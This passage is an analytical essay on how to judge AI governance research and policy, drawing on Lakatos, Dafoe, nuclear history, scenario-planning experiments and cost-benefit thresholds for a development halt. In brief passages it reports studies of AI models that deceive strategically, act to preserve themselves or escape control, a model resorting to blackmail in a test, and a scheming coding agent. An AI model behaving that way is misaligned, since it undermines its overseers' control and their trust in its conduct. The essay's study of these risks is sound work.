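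A 5% chance that inspectors would miss a hidden cluster of chips could be a good reason to pay for a test of the inspectors, even if it is not a reason to reject a treaty.

Pursuing an agenda still needs some justification, because there are far more questions than researchers. Laudan's rule was to pursue whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest. John Dalton's atomic theory had serious difficulties in the early 19th century, but it predicted that elements combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists plenty to measure. Fischer objects that a new theory has no record to judge and that past progress may not continue. The measured rate of progress also depends on the period chosen. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particle since the Higgs boson in 2012, so their progress looks poor over a decade but not over a century. Slow progress can also mean that hardly anyone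 is working on the problem, as Dafoe said in 2018 of AI governance.

Later philosophers have paid more attention to what researchers could do next. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, compare the knowledge a project is likely to produce with its cost. Some projects are attractive because any result would be informative. Physicists expected to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. A trial in which one team hides AI training jobs and another looks for them has the same advantage and costs much less.

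In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue that responsible research with a practical aim must also be worth pursuing as a way of gaining knowledge. They apply this to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which needs a workable method and some chance of success, as well as benefits that outweigh its dangers. By this standard, high stakes alone don't justify a research question, though governance researchers often defend their questions that way. Preventing a dictator from misusing superintelligence in 2090 could matter enormously and still be a bad research topic in 2026 if nobody has a way to make progress on it.

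Even good judges may be unable to pick the best long-range projects. The philosopher Jamie Shaw examined studies comparing reviewers' scores with how well the research later did, and concluded that success is somewhat predictable over less than five years but not over longer periods. If he is right, a funder has little basis for ranking proposals about 2060 and should probably support several approaches. Šešelja and colleagues favour such variety because a field needs alternatives in case its leading theory fails. They add that researchers can agree on which theories are promising and still work on different ones.

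### Lakatos's test

After a few years a funder also has a record to examine. Imre Lakatos, who worked in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, proposed a way to judge one. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that he evaluated whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of central claims, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a surrounding belt of assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails. It is progressive if it meets two conditions:

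1. Each revision predicts something new, which neither rival programmes nor common knowledge would lead people to expect.
2. At least some of these predictions come true.

If the revisions only explain what has already happened, or their new predictions keep failing, the programme is degenerating.

This test is less strict than Popper's. Copernicus's theory implied that some stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the sun, but for nearly three centuries nobody could detect the shift. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and in 1838 they had instruments good enough to detect it.

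A programme can also recover after failing the test. In 1974 a paper written with Lakatos's encouragement judged the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment to be degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported that the children and grandchildren of earlier test-takers were scoring far higher, a gain that heredity couldn't explain.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought such reversals left Lakatos with a dilemma. If scientists have to abandon degenerating programmes, they will lose some that would have recovered. If they don't have to, they can continue with any programme, whatever its record. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not telling anyone what to do, and that people could continue with a degenerating one if they admitted its failures. This is a weak answer for a philosopher who wanted to separate good science from bad. The dilemma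 is less serious for a funder, who can respond to a poor record by paying for three projects instead of ten.

### Three revisions

AI governance research is too varied to be a single programme, but many of its researchers share the central claims that advanced AI could do extreme harm and that better institutions could make such harm less likely. They have kept those claims while revising many of their other views.

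In a 2020 essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe broadened the case for AI governance research. Many people had come to the subject by imagining one AI vastly more capable than any human, and critics thought this assumed too much. Dafoe added that many narrower systems might together outperform people, or that AI might change the world without any superintelligence, as steam power and electricity did. He compared this last possibility to the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change, though no one person was to blame. His 2018 agenda had already included some of these dangers, but he now gave them more weight.

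This revision does poorly on Lakatos's test. Most of the additions describe what AI could do, so they increase the number of outcomes that would support the field's claims but add few that would refute them. Dafoe also says that the comparison with steam power is close to what most economists and policy analysts think, and Lakatos gave no credit for predicting what people already expected. The revision may still have been an improvement, because a planner needs claims that are likely to be true, whether or not economists already believe them.

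Dafoe revised another claim in a discussion below the essay. He had written that intense competition pushes developers to cut corners on safety. A reader objected that makers of cars and baby products compete by advertising safety, and that competition leads to too little safety mainly when other people bear the risk. Dafoe replied that he had meant safety for the developer and perhaps the world, not for customers. He suggested defining "safety" to include only the aspects of safety that don't help a developer win.

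That definition makes the claim almost true by definition, since any safety that competition rewards no longer counts. Lakatos described the same danger in mathematics. For a cube, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and mathematicians once conjectured that every polyhedron gives 2. A cube with a cubic hollow gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A defender of the conjecture can exclude hollow shapes, then shapes with tunnels, and end up claiming only that the formula holds for the shapes for which it holds.

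In the better part of his reply, Dafoe made two real predictions. He measured competitive pressure by how much a little more effort improves a developer's chance of winning. The pressure is low when one developer is far ahead and can be high when two are level, so he expected developers to cut more corners in a close race. He added that this can happen even if the developer alone bears the risk, which contradicts the reader. Researchers could check the first prediction by comparing how long companies test their models when a rival is one month behind and when it is six months behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since loosened safety promises with their rivals in mind, which fits the general claim about competition but doesn't show that close races are worse.

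MIRI's work on algorithms does better on the first of Lakatos's conditions. Barnett and Scher's warning that better algorithms might reduce the need for chips was compatible with almost any rate of improvement. MIRI's later estimate of 60-fold a year would be wrong if developers needed a tenth as much computing power to match a year-old model, rather than a sixtieth. The estimate was also inconvenient for MIRI, because its proposed agreement relies on controlling chips. The work would meet the second condition only if developers matched last year's models with roughly the predicted amount of computing power.

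### Research as preparation

Dafoe would probably think that these tests miss most of what governance research is for. In his 2020 essay, he describes how researchers produce assets that a chief executive, general or diplomat later uses to make an important decision. These assets include answers to questions, trained people, professional contacts, credibility and a shared understanding of the risks. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the specific findings. For technical AI safety, he thought the share was smaller but still more than half.

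His main example is international control of AI. A plan written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail" because so much depends on which governments are involved, what they fear and how the technology works. But people who try to write one learn about the problem and can use that knowledge when the real situation arises. He quotes Eisenhower's maxim that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. He still advises most researchers to concentrate on writing good papers, much as governments fund basic research on its merits while hoping it will also produce trained scientists and new businesses. He also expects written answers to matter more as a problem becomes urgent and specific.

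Dafoe's prediction about plans is bold enough that it could prove false. If the United States and China signed something close to AI 2040 in 2029 and it worked, that would count against him, although he could say that three years isn't "many years". His 80% figure is harder to check, and he gives no calculation for it. The Institute for Law & AI's 2024 memo is slight evidence against his view, because a planner could have used its account of export controls without ever meeting the people who wrote it. Researchers could ask the officials behind 50 decisions on AI whether they had relied on a document or an adviser, but this would measure only influence, not whether the adviser was right.

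### The nuclear precedent

Dafoe supports his account with the history of nuclear weapons. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and some of their political consequences. This helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee that the world would need international control to avoid a dangerous arms race. But Wells couldn't have known the details that mattered when governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, such as espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials.

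The most serious proposal was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which recommended an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work. Dafoe thinks it depended on the brilliance of technical experts such as Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost stopped it, and the financier Bernard Baruch distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts on many subjects should be ready in advance and trusted by the people making the decision.

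Wells is good evidence that someone can foresee an important danger decades ahead without having a usable plan. The rest of the history supports Dafoe less. The negotiations failed, so they don't show that preparation worked. Bush and Oppenheimer also gained much of their expertise by directing wartime science and building the bomb, not by studying how to govern it. A government following their example might train engineers at AI companies in diplomacy instead of funding governance researchers.

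Foresight also had a downside. In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and helped start the American programme. Dafoe notes that Groves, one of the best-placed experts, persuaded officials that the American monopoly would last a long time. He succeeded partly because he controlled the information that could have corrected him, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Authority and access made his mistake more harmful, so they are valuable only when the expert who has them is right.

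A single case chosen with hindsight couldn't settle the matter. The negotiations failed, so people can say that the experts needed more influence, but people could also have credited the experts if the negotiations had succeeded. If an observer would draw the same lesson from either result, the result is not evidence for that lesson.

### What would show that planning doesn't help

The same difficulty affects the claim that planning is valuable even when plans fail. Its defenders can credit planning if the plan works, and can say the planners were better prepared if it doesn't. Unless someone specifies what being better prepared would look like, nothing could count against the claim.

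An experiment could test the claim that planning for one AI crisis helps officials handle a different one. Organisers would randomly divide teams of officials into two groups. One group would spend two days planning for the theft of an AI model, and the other would spend two days in general briefings about AI. Both would then face a simulated crisis that the plan doesn't cover, such as an AI agent spreading through rented servers. Judges who didn't know which group a team was in would record how long each team took to find the right legal power and how many serious mistakes it made. If the claim is right, the planners should do better. It would be evidence against the claim if they did no better, and stronger evidence if they did worse because they tried to follow the wrong plan.

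The experiment would need many teams. With 20 in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it were very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 400 teams in each group.

Researchers have run some experiments on scenario planning in business and engineering. Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. By the students' own ratings, it also improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. But people who have just spent hours on an exercise may overrate how much it helped them, as the programmers in METR's study did with AI.

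*Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design* reports a study in which working engineers as well as students considered a trade-off between the environmental and financial merits of a new technology, with or without scenarios. Questionnaire responses showed that scenarios benefited six of seven good decision-making practices, but the effect was small.

Results on executives are harder to interpret. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes workshops in which executives made strategic choices before and after they considered scenarios. The scenarios often changed their choices, usually towards more flexible options, but not their confidence. Scenarios can therefore influence experienced people, but flexibility costs money, so whether the change helped depends on whether they needed it. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning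 on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016), a study of four companies, participants moved towards more intuitive ways of deciding. That might suit managers who know their industry well, but it could be a bad sign in officials facing a kind of crisis nobody has experienced.

These experiments measured how people decided but not how their decisions turned out. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, evidence on executives' judgement was "almost nonexistent" and the few earlier experiments had conflicting results. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) also found that little research had tested the effects of scenarios and forecasts. Advocates are more confident than this evidence justifies. For example, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls scenario planning critical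 for strategists in times of radical uncertainty.

Even a helpful exercise may not affect policy. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*, a review of research on scenarios, warns that well-made scenarios can fail because they contain irrelevant information, lack the support of key people or ignore how institutions work. This is a problem for Dafoe's account too, since an asset can affect a decision only if a decision-maker uses it.

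The evidence gives modest support to the claim that scenarios change how people think, and very little to the claim that they lead to better results. Most of this evidence comes from commercial decisions, which may be a poor guide to decisions in an AI emergency. Kokotajlo's team could add to this evidence by comparing the later decisions of officials who have played its AI war games with those of similar officials who haven't.

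### What the research costs

If the benefits of a research agenda are uncertain, it matters more what else its researchers could study. Someone who studies how to control superintelligence could instead study systems that are already harming people. The Regulatory Institute, commenting on Dafoe's essay, mentioned Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded repayments many welfare recipients didn't owe. Dafoe thinks the two kinds of work support each other, because both need people who understand AI and subjects such as competition law or international security. That is plausible for work on a chip registry or a law on automated decisions, but less plausible as a claim about every topic in the field. One reader doubted that knowing about nuclear weapons would help anyone reduce inequality.

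A field that trains its own experts can also end up with experts who agree with each other. Dafoe's list of assets includes screening and placing junior researchers, and giving prestige to people with "thoughtful perspectives on long term risks", but it is easy to judge people thoughtful when they share your assumptions. Many of the experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, had been to effective altruism meetups. This doesn't make their estimates wrong, but agreement among ten such people is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who came to the subject separately. Dafoe himself wanted the field to have close links to other disciplines. A funder could check for this problem by counting how many of the researchers it supports think the risk is small.

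Funders can distort a field without asking anyone to be dishonest. Dafoe observes that grant applicants have an incentive to tell a compelling story about the value of their work. A charity founded to prevent catastrophe may find alarming results more compelling, while an AI company may prefer reassuring ones.

Suppose 20 equally competent teams estimate some risk, and ten say 5% while ten say 15%, for an average of 10%. If a worried charity renews the grants of eight teams that said 15% and four that said 5%, the average among the teams still working will rise to about 11.7%, even if none of them has changed its estimate. An AI company that preferred reassuring results, and renewed the grants of four teams that said 15% and eight that said 5%, would lower the average to about 8.3%.

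## Standards that separate useful planning from speculation

A funder who can't measure the benefits of governance research still has to distinguish a careful plan from a frightening or comforting story. Seven standards can help:

1. People can recognise the condition when it occurs.
2. The author says what would count against the claim, and by when.
3. The claim leads people to expect something that a named rival claim doesn't.
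4. The author records revisions.
5. An answer would change some decision.
6. The scenarios include some in which the recommended policy does harm.
7. The author's confidence doesn't exceed what people have tested.

Anyone who recommends a policy should be able to name a decision that depends on the research, describe how the policy could do harm, and be no more confident than the testing so far supports. If the plan is to wait for a warning, it should also specify a warning that people can recognise. Claims can also be judged by how clearly they set a deadline, how much they differ from rival claims, and how well their revisions are recorded. These are matters of degree, so a claim can do badly on all three and still be worth acting on.

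### Why these seven

A plan that takes effect only when something happens needs a condition that officials can recognise before they know the outcome. "If an AI copies itself onto rented servers, the cloud company must shut them down" gives them something to look for, while "if AI becomes too powerful" doesn't. But a condition can be easy to recognise and have little to do with the danger. Officials can check whether a company used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, but Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that this can be a poor guide to the risk. Precautions that are always in place don't need such a condition. A building code protects people in an earthquake even though nobody can tell when one is about to strike.

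An author who says what would count against a claim, and by when, can't explain away every result. The prediction that a chatbot will accept longer documents by June meets this standard but doesn't help anyone plan for transformative AI. By contrast, the scientists who first studied the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who point out that this prediction led people to check. A government that had refused to pay for measurements until it had evidence of damage might never have found any. A claim is more useful the sooner and more cheaply people can test it, but one that takes a long time to test can still be useful.

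The rival claim has to be one that somebody holds. "AI will be more capable in 2035 than it is today" differs clearly from the view that progress will reverse, which hardly anyone holds. Sometimes people can act without deciding which rival is right. For example, a company whose model resorts to blackmail in a test should keep it away from private emails, whether the model's drives are alien or humanlike.

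A record of revisions helps readers distinguish a forecaster who learns from one who quietly rewrites old forecasts. Keeping one is easy, so authors have little excuse not to. But a forecaster can record every revision and still be wrong each time, and a warning can be sound without such a record. Authors can also revise too little. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the scenarios that American officials wrote in the mid-2000s kept shaping the country's list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

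Research counts as planning only if it could change a decision, though research that couldn't may still be good science or philosophy. Jackson and colleagues find much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk difficult to use for choosing safeguards, setting risk thresholds or comparing policies. Useful planning also requires questions that researchers can answer now. Knowing whether the AIs of 2045 will be honest would change almost every decision about them, but nobody can find out yet.

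Considering how a policy could do harm can improve it. In the earlier example, the planner added court approval and an expiry date only after she imagined a leader misusing the emergency powers. However, a long list of possible harms doesn't make a policy good, and someone who opposes every policy can always think of another harm. The time spent looking for harms should depend on how much power the policy creates. A rule that companies must keep their test results for five years might need an afternoon's thought, while a world agency that can shut down data centres would need far more.

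A run of good results can cause overconfidence as easily as a frightening theory can. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the disaster of 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. But even if every launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed about 39% of the time. Avoiding overconfidence isn't enough, since the claim "AI may or may not be dangerous" does that and is still useless. Acting on a risk can also make sense when confidence in it is low, which is why people insure houses that they are almost certain won't burn down.

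### Five cases

The table applies the standards to two theories, a claim about a lever, a plan and a planning method. The catastrophe thesis is that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. The iteration thesis is that developers can make AI safe by releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

| Standard | Catastrophe thesis | Iteration thesis | Compute as a lever | AI 2040 | Capability-based planning |
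|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable condition | Partly: no agreed test for superintelligence | Partly: people might notice a sudden jump too late | Yes: officials can count chips | Mostly: a treaty is obvious, "solved" alignment isn't | Partly: clear crises, but no triggers for investing |
| What would count against it, and by when | Partly: survival would, but there is no date | Partly: a fault nobody can correct would, but there is no date | Mostly: smuggling and rivals' progress, rarely with a date | Partly: trials of inspections, but probably not of the whole plan | Partly: more raters could overturn the ranking |
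| Differs from a named rival | Partly: from "niceness comes easily" more than from "human drives" | Partly: supporters give no success rate for fixes | Partly: the evidence so far is weak | Partly: nobody can observe both futures | Barely: no comparison with ordinary risk rankings |
| Revisions recorded | Disputed | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Too new to tell |
| Would change a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
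| Includes harm from the policy | Yes, for MIRI's proposed halt | Partly: supporters consider a sudden jump but doubt it | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Confidence fits the tests | No | No | Depends on the wording | Mostly | Yes |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because a good record of revisions can't make up for failing to consider how a policy might do harm.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape its developers' control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. The overall verdict was that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the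 evidence and isn't a probability.

Seven assessments gave some support to the claim that models deceive strategically, though the models might have been matching patterns in artificial prompts. The two studies of whether AI can copy itself had conflicting results. On balance, the evidence counted slightly against situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use.

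This evidence falls well short of making it nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, particularly since losing control of an AI needn't lead to extinction. But it doesn't favour confidence in iteration either. Uuk and colleagues attribute the weak verdict to the limits of the tests, not to reassuring results, and the models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. Barnett and colleagues think the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. Those precedents are a sensible place to start looking, but a risk can be real without one, as it was for Challenger, the first shuttle to be lost.

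Even when nobody can test a conclusion, people can set out the argument for it so that others can see where it might fail. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does this with Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering. Engineers judge how well the evidence supports each step, work out how much confidence that justifies in the conclusion, and look for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine a step. The paper applies the method to a fictional company's scheming coding agent and to the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The routes to harm were easier to list and the safeguards more plausible for the coding agent than for a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

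Planners can justifiably be confident that chip controls raise a rival's costs, but not that the controls can keep a capability from a determined rival for years.

AI 2040 describes more of its own weaknesses than most plans do. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, reports the team's estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The team assumes that China would use the remaining 1.5% for a secret military project, and calculates that the project would take more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. If there were a million chips, 1.5% would be 15,000, enough for a hidden cluster of the size that the registry in the earlier example was meant to rule out. The plan therefore depends on the team's calculation of the time as well as on the inspectors. If better algorithms made those chips dangerous within three years,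 the treaty would have only that long to work, instead of a decade.

The plan covers harms unevenly. Alexander lists several dangers of going too slowly: the treaty could collapse, hidden chips could become more useful, and people could suffer wars or pandemics that AI might have helped prevent. But he also says that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests. An appendix does consider regulators who defer too much to companies and a leader who decides to race ahead. A government adopting the plan would need to give those failures as much attention as cheating by China.

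Alexander also gives a test of his own view, writing that he is "wrong about everything" if AI is on course to bring only a few clever innovations in the 2040s. The test is clear but comes late, and an earlier one would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to support a treaty in 2028.

Capability-based planning does best on confidence because Mengesha and colleagues claim little and say they don't hold their preliminary results strongly. The untested claim is that a government using their method would handle a crisis better than one that ranked risks by likelihood and impact. Organisers of simulated emergencies could test both this claim and the claim that planning for one crisis helps with another.

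### When a state may act on a contested belief

A government that acts on an uncertain claim, unlike a researcher who studies it, may have to restrict people who don't believe it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that they could reasonably reject. They think a government owes a fuller explanation when a policy is burdensome, especially if the burden falls unevenly. For example, a ban on publishing the weights of AI models would take something valuable from researchers and small companies because of a danger they might not believe in. Officials who act on a forecaster's hunch have to be able to explain it to the public, which a private company doesn't have to do.

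Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against justifying policy solely by the size of a possible disaster. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and even a 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. If officials simply multiply the probability by the number of deaths, almost any probability will seem to justify drastic action. If they also count everyone who might ever be born, preventing extinction will always outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes it rational to believe, because the possible reward is infinite.

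The principle justifies demanding explanations, but it can't settle what a government should do. Nearly every important belief about advanced AI is controversial, including the belief of the principle's proponents that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If officials could act on none of these beliefs, they would leave companies free to build whatever they liked. That would expose people to a danger based on another contested belief, that the danger is small.

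A defender could answer that a state bears more responsibility for what it forbids than for what it fails to prevent, but governments don't always accept this. They make drug companies show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, even to willing buyers. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes the precautionary principle, a general version of this approach, which shifts the burden of proof to a technology's promoters and requires asking what benefits would justify its spread. Applied strictly, the principle would block much harmless software, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never hurt anyone.

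Narayanan and Kapoor's position is less strict than their principle suggests. They write that policies with lower stakes, such as preparing for economic disruption, have less need to satisfy every reasonable person. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. One reader of the essay asked why governments shouldn't also make sure their policies would help if the risk were high. A policy that meets both conditions would be easy to justify, but the policies that would help most if the risk were high may have significant downsides if it is negligible.

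### Scientific caution and its price

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, worries a good deal about extinction but has more sympathy for this argument than most people who share her fears. *Science and speculation* (Cotra 2026) compares science to a court. Judges exclude rumours about a defendant, even when they are useful evidence, because a system that admitted them would convict too many innocent people. Scientists also have conservative rules, such as peer review and announcing a study's methods in advance. These rules slow science down, but they produce facts that people with very different starting beliefs can agree on. Cotra fears that a government that relaxed them would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful laws on AI.

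Science can also be very slow, and a claim that is speculative when first made isn't necessarily wrong. The chemist Svante Arrhenius first estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet. By Cotra's reckoning, scientists took about another 80 years to reach something like a consensus.

Cotra thinks that with AI, the same caution has a serious chance of getting people killed, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. Her example is METR's trial with programmers. The trial's design stopped working when METR tried to repeat it with newer tools. But she doesn't think the research is hopeless. People used to argue about whether companies would build AI agents, connect them to the internet and let them work unsupervised, and everyone now knows the answers. She hopes scientists will agree about the dangers in time to support serious technical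 standards, because rapid progress in AI also produces evidence quickly.

That hope would be easier to assess if she had said how likely agreement was or what it would look like. A reader asked her how likely she thought it was. One possible test is whether, by the end of 2028, 80% of a panel split equally between worried and sceptical researchers would endorse the same list of dangerous capabilities and the same way of testing for them.

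Her comparison with courts also suggests a solution that she doesn't develop. American prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt to imprison someone, but someone suing for damages usually has to show only that their case is more likely true than not, and police can get a search warrant with even less evidence. A government could likewise require about as much evidence as a warrant does before inspecting an AI company, and something closer to what a criminal conviction requires before shutting it down.

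### Treating uncertainty as safety

People waiting for better evidence still need some view of the danger. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander criticises the reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. His target was the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction from AI was one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead with AI.

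Alexander looks for a version of the argument that works, using the example of an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth:

- Someone might say that new things rarely kill everyone. But there is no record of alien starships to consult, and for AI people can choose the record that suits them. About a hundred major inventions since the start of farming have failed to kill humanity. On the other hand, by Alexander's count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times.
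- Someone might list a hundred things the aliens could want and conclude that the chance of an attack is 1%. But the items on the list needn't be equally likely, and a longer list wouldn't make anyone safer.
- Someone might say that a danger without evidence has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had studied the question.

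These are good objections to treating uncertainty as safety, but his own alternative is also weak. He says someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. By that rule, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" would each get 50%, although at most one of them can be true. His own 33% estimate of extinction comes from thinking about the question, not from this rule, so he has to defend it separately.

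Cowen's argument is stronger as advice than as a forecast. He could say that societies have usually done well by letting people try new things whose effects nobody could predict. That approach has a good record, but nobody would be alive to examine the record if an earlier invention had killed everyone. The approach is also less reliable for an invention that might make its own decisions.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists its premises, including that unfalsifiable claims are religious speculation, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and that claims about AI destroying humanity are both unfalsifiable and extraordinary. Whether a claim seems extraordinary depends on which past cases someone compares it to. Human extinction seems extraordinary to someone thinking of past inventions,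 but someone thinking of extinct human species might find it extraordinary that people could keep control of something far more intelligent than themselves.

None of this shows that the danger is large. Arguing that disaster is probable because nobody knows the risk would be just as bad. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the fallacy as long as they say only that supporters of restrictions have to justify them, and don't infer from the lack of a reliable estimate that the risk is low.

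### Evidence as a reason to delay

Demands for evidence can also be a tactic for opposing regulation. Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy with what opponents of regulation said about tobacco in 1965 and fossil fuels in 1990. They invite readers to guess which debate each quotation came from, which is hard because the quotations are so similar.

An honest sceptic and a lobbyist would both ask for more evidence, so the resemblance is little help in telling them apart. The evidence also differed. By 1965, researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, so it was unreasonable to ask for more before acting. Uuk and colleagues, however, found only weak evidence for loss of control over AI.

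Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that the people who would have to produce the evidence often have reasons not to. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later see the record. Companies also fund much of the research, and some harms are harder to measure than others. A government that waits for evidence under these conditions may wait a long time, whether or not there is a danger.

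Companies can also influence officials through the evidence they do supply. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier work that described AI regulation as vulnerable to "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying large volumes of technically complex information. It distinguishes experts who offer evidence for a policy they favour from "honest brokers", whose evidence widens the range of options. An agency with few technical staff would struggle to notice what an expert favouring one policy had left out.

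Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They conclude that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce better evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering powerful models, assessing risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. By their count, as of February 2025 the United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one of the 15, the creation of a national AI institute.

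Researchers who want strong evidence before governments take highly committal measures could accept most of this. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by 17 such researchers, partly because five had business affiliations that the article didn't originally disclose. But the researchers asked for a high standard of evidence for highly committal policy, and a duty to report accidents isn't highly committal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also supports treating prediction, modelling and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harms.

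California has roughly followed this pattern. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and said that managing AI risk had to be based on science and fact. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

### A reporting duty and a halt

A policy should face a higher burden of proof the more it would cost if the danger isn't real, and the harder it is to reverse. For example, a danger might cause a loss of 10,000 units if it is real and the government does nothing. A duty to report accidents would cost 1 unit in total and reduce that loss by 2%, or 200 units. A ten-year halt to developing more powerful AI would cost 200 units a year and reduce the loss by 60%, or 6,000 units. These numbers are invented, but the method works with others.

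If a policy loses L when there is no danger and gains G when there is, it is worth adopting instead of doing nothing if the probability of danger is above

L ÷ (L + G).

| Policy | Loss if there is no danger | Net gain if there is | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Halt that ends after a year if there is no danger | 200 | 4,000 | 4.8% |
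| Halt that lasts ten years whatever people learn | 2,000 | 4,000 | 33% |

Someone who puts the probability of the danger at 1% should support the reporting duty and oppose both halts. Making the halt reversible lowers the probability needed to justify it from 33% to about 5%, but doesn't make it more effective against the danger.

The government could also wait a year for better evidence before deciding. Suppose that if the danger is real, waiting has a 20% chance of making a halt too late, which is an expected loss of 0.2 × 4,000 = 800. Halting immediately is better than waiting only if the probability that the danger is real is above 200 ÷ (200 + 800) = 20% for the reversible halt, or about 71% for the fixed one. An immediate halt therefore requires a much higher probability of danger when waiting is relatively safe than when waiting would probably make a halt too late.

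These results favour reversible policies, but a halt may be hard to reverse in practice. Reversing it requires somebody to establish within a year that there is no danger, which the halt could prevent if the evidence has to come from more powerful models. The agencies that enforce it might also resist giving up their powers. In its proposal for an international agreement, MIRI concedes that the agreement would create some risk of authoritarianism and give up benefits that AI could have brought. If a halt had a 5% chance of leading to a dictatorship with a loss of 5,000 units, its expected loss would rise by 250 units. The probability needed to justify the reversible halt would then rise from 4.8% to about 11%, even in comparison with doing nothing.

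The calculation also shows where Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with Pascal's wager applies. If someone counted future generations and raised the loss from 10,000 to 1 million units, even the ten-year halt would be worthwhile above about 0.33%. Two citizens could agree on the evidence and still disagree about the halt because they value the distant future differently. Researchers can't settle that disagreement, but a legislature could, after a public debate in which supporters of a halt had to explain both their estimate of the danger and the value they placed on preventing it.

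A reporting duty should need only a "weakly plausible" danger and a good reason to think the reports would be useful. Even so, small companies may struggle with the paperwork, and thieves could steal sensitive reports. The duty could also lead to stricter rules later, but Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded lawmakers, which they consider a proper use of evidence. The more serious problem is that reports help only if the government employs people who can act on them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that laws like SB 53 assume somebody in government can investigate what companies report and contain the danger.

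For a halt, a government should ask for much more:

- realistic tests in which AI showed a dangerous ability, or an indicator that officials had agreed on before anyone reached it
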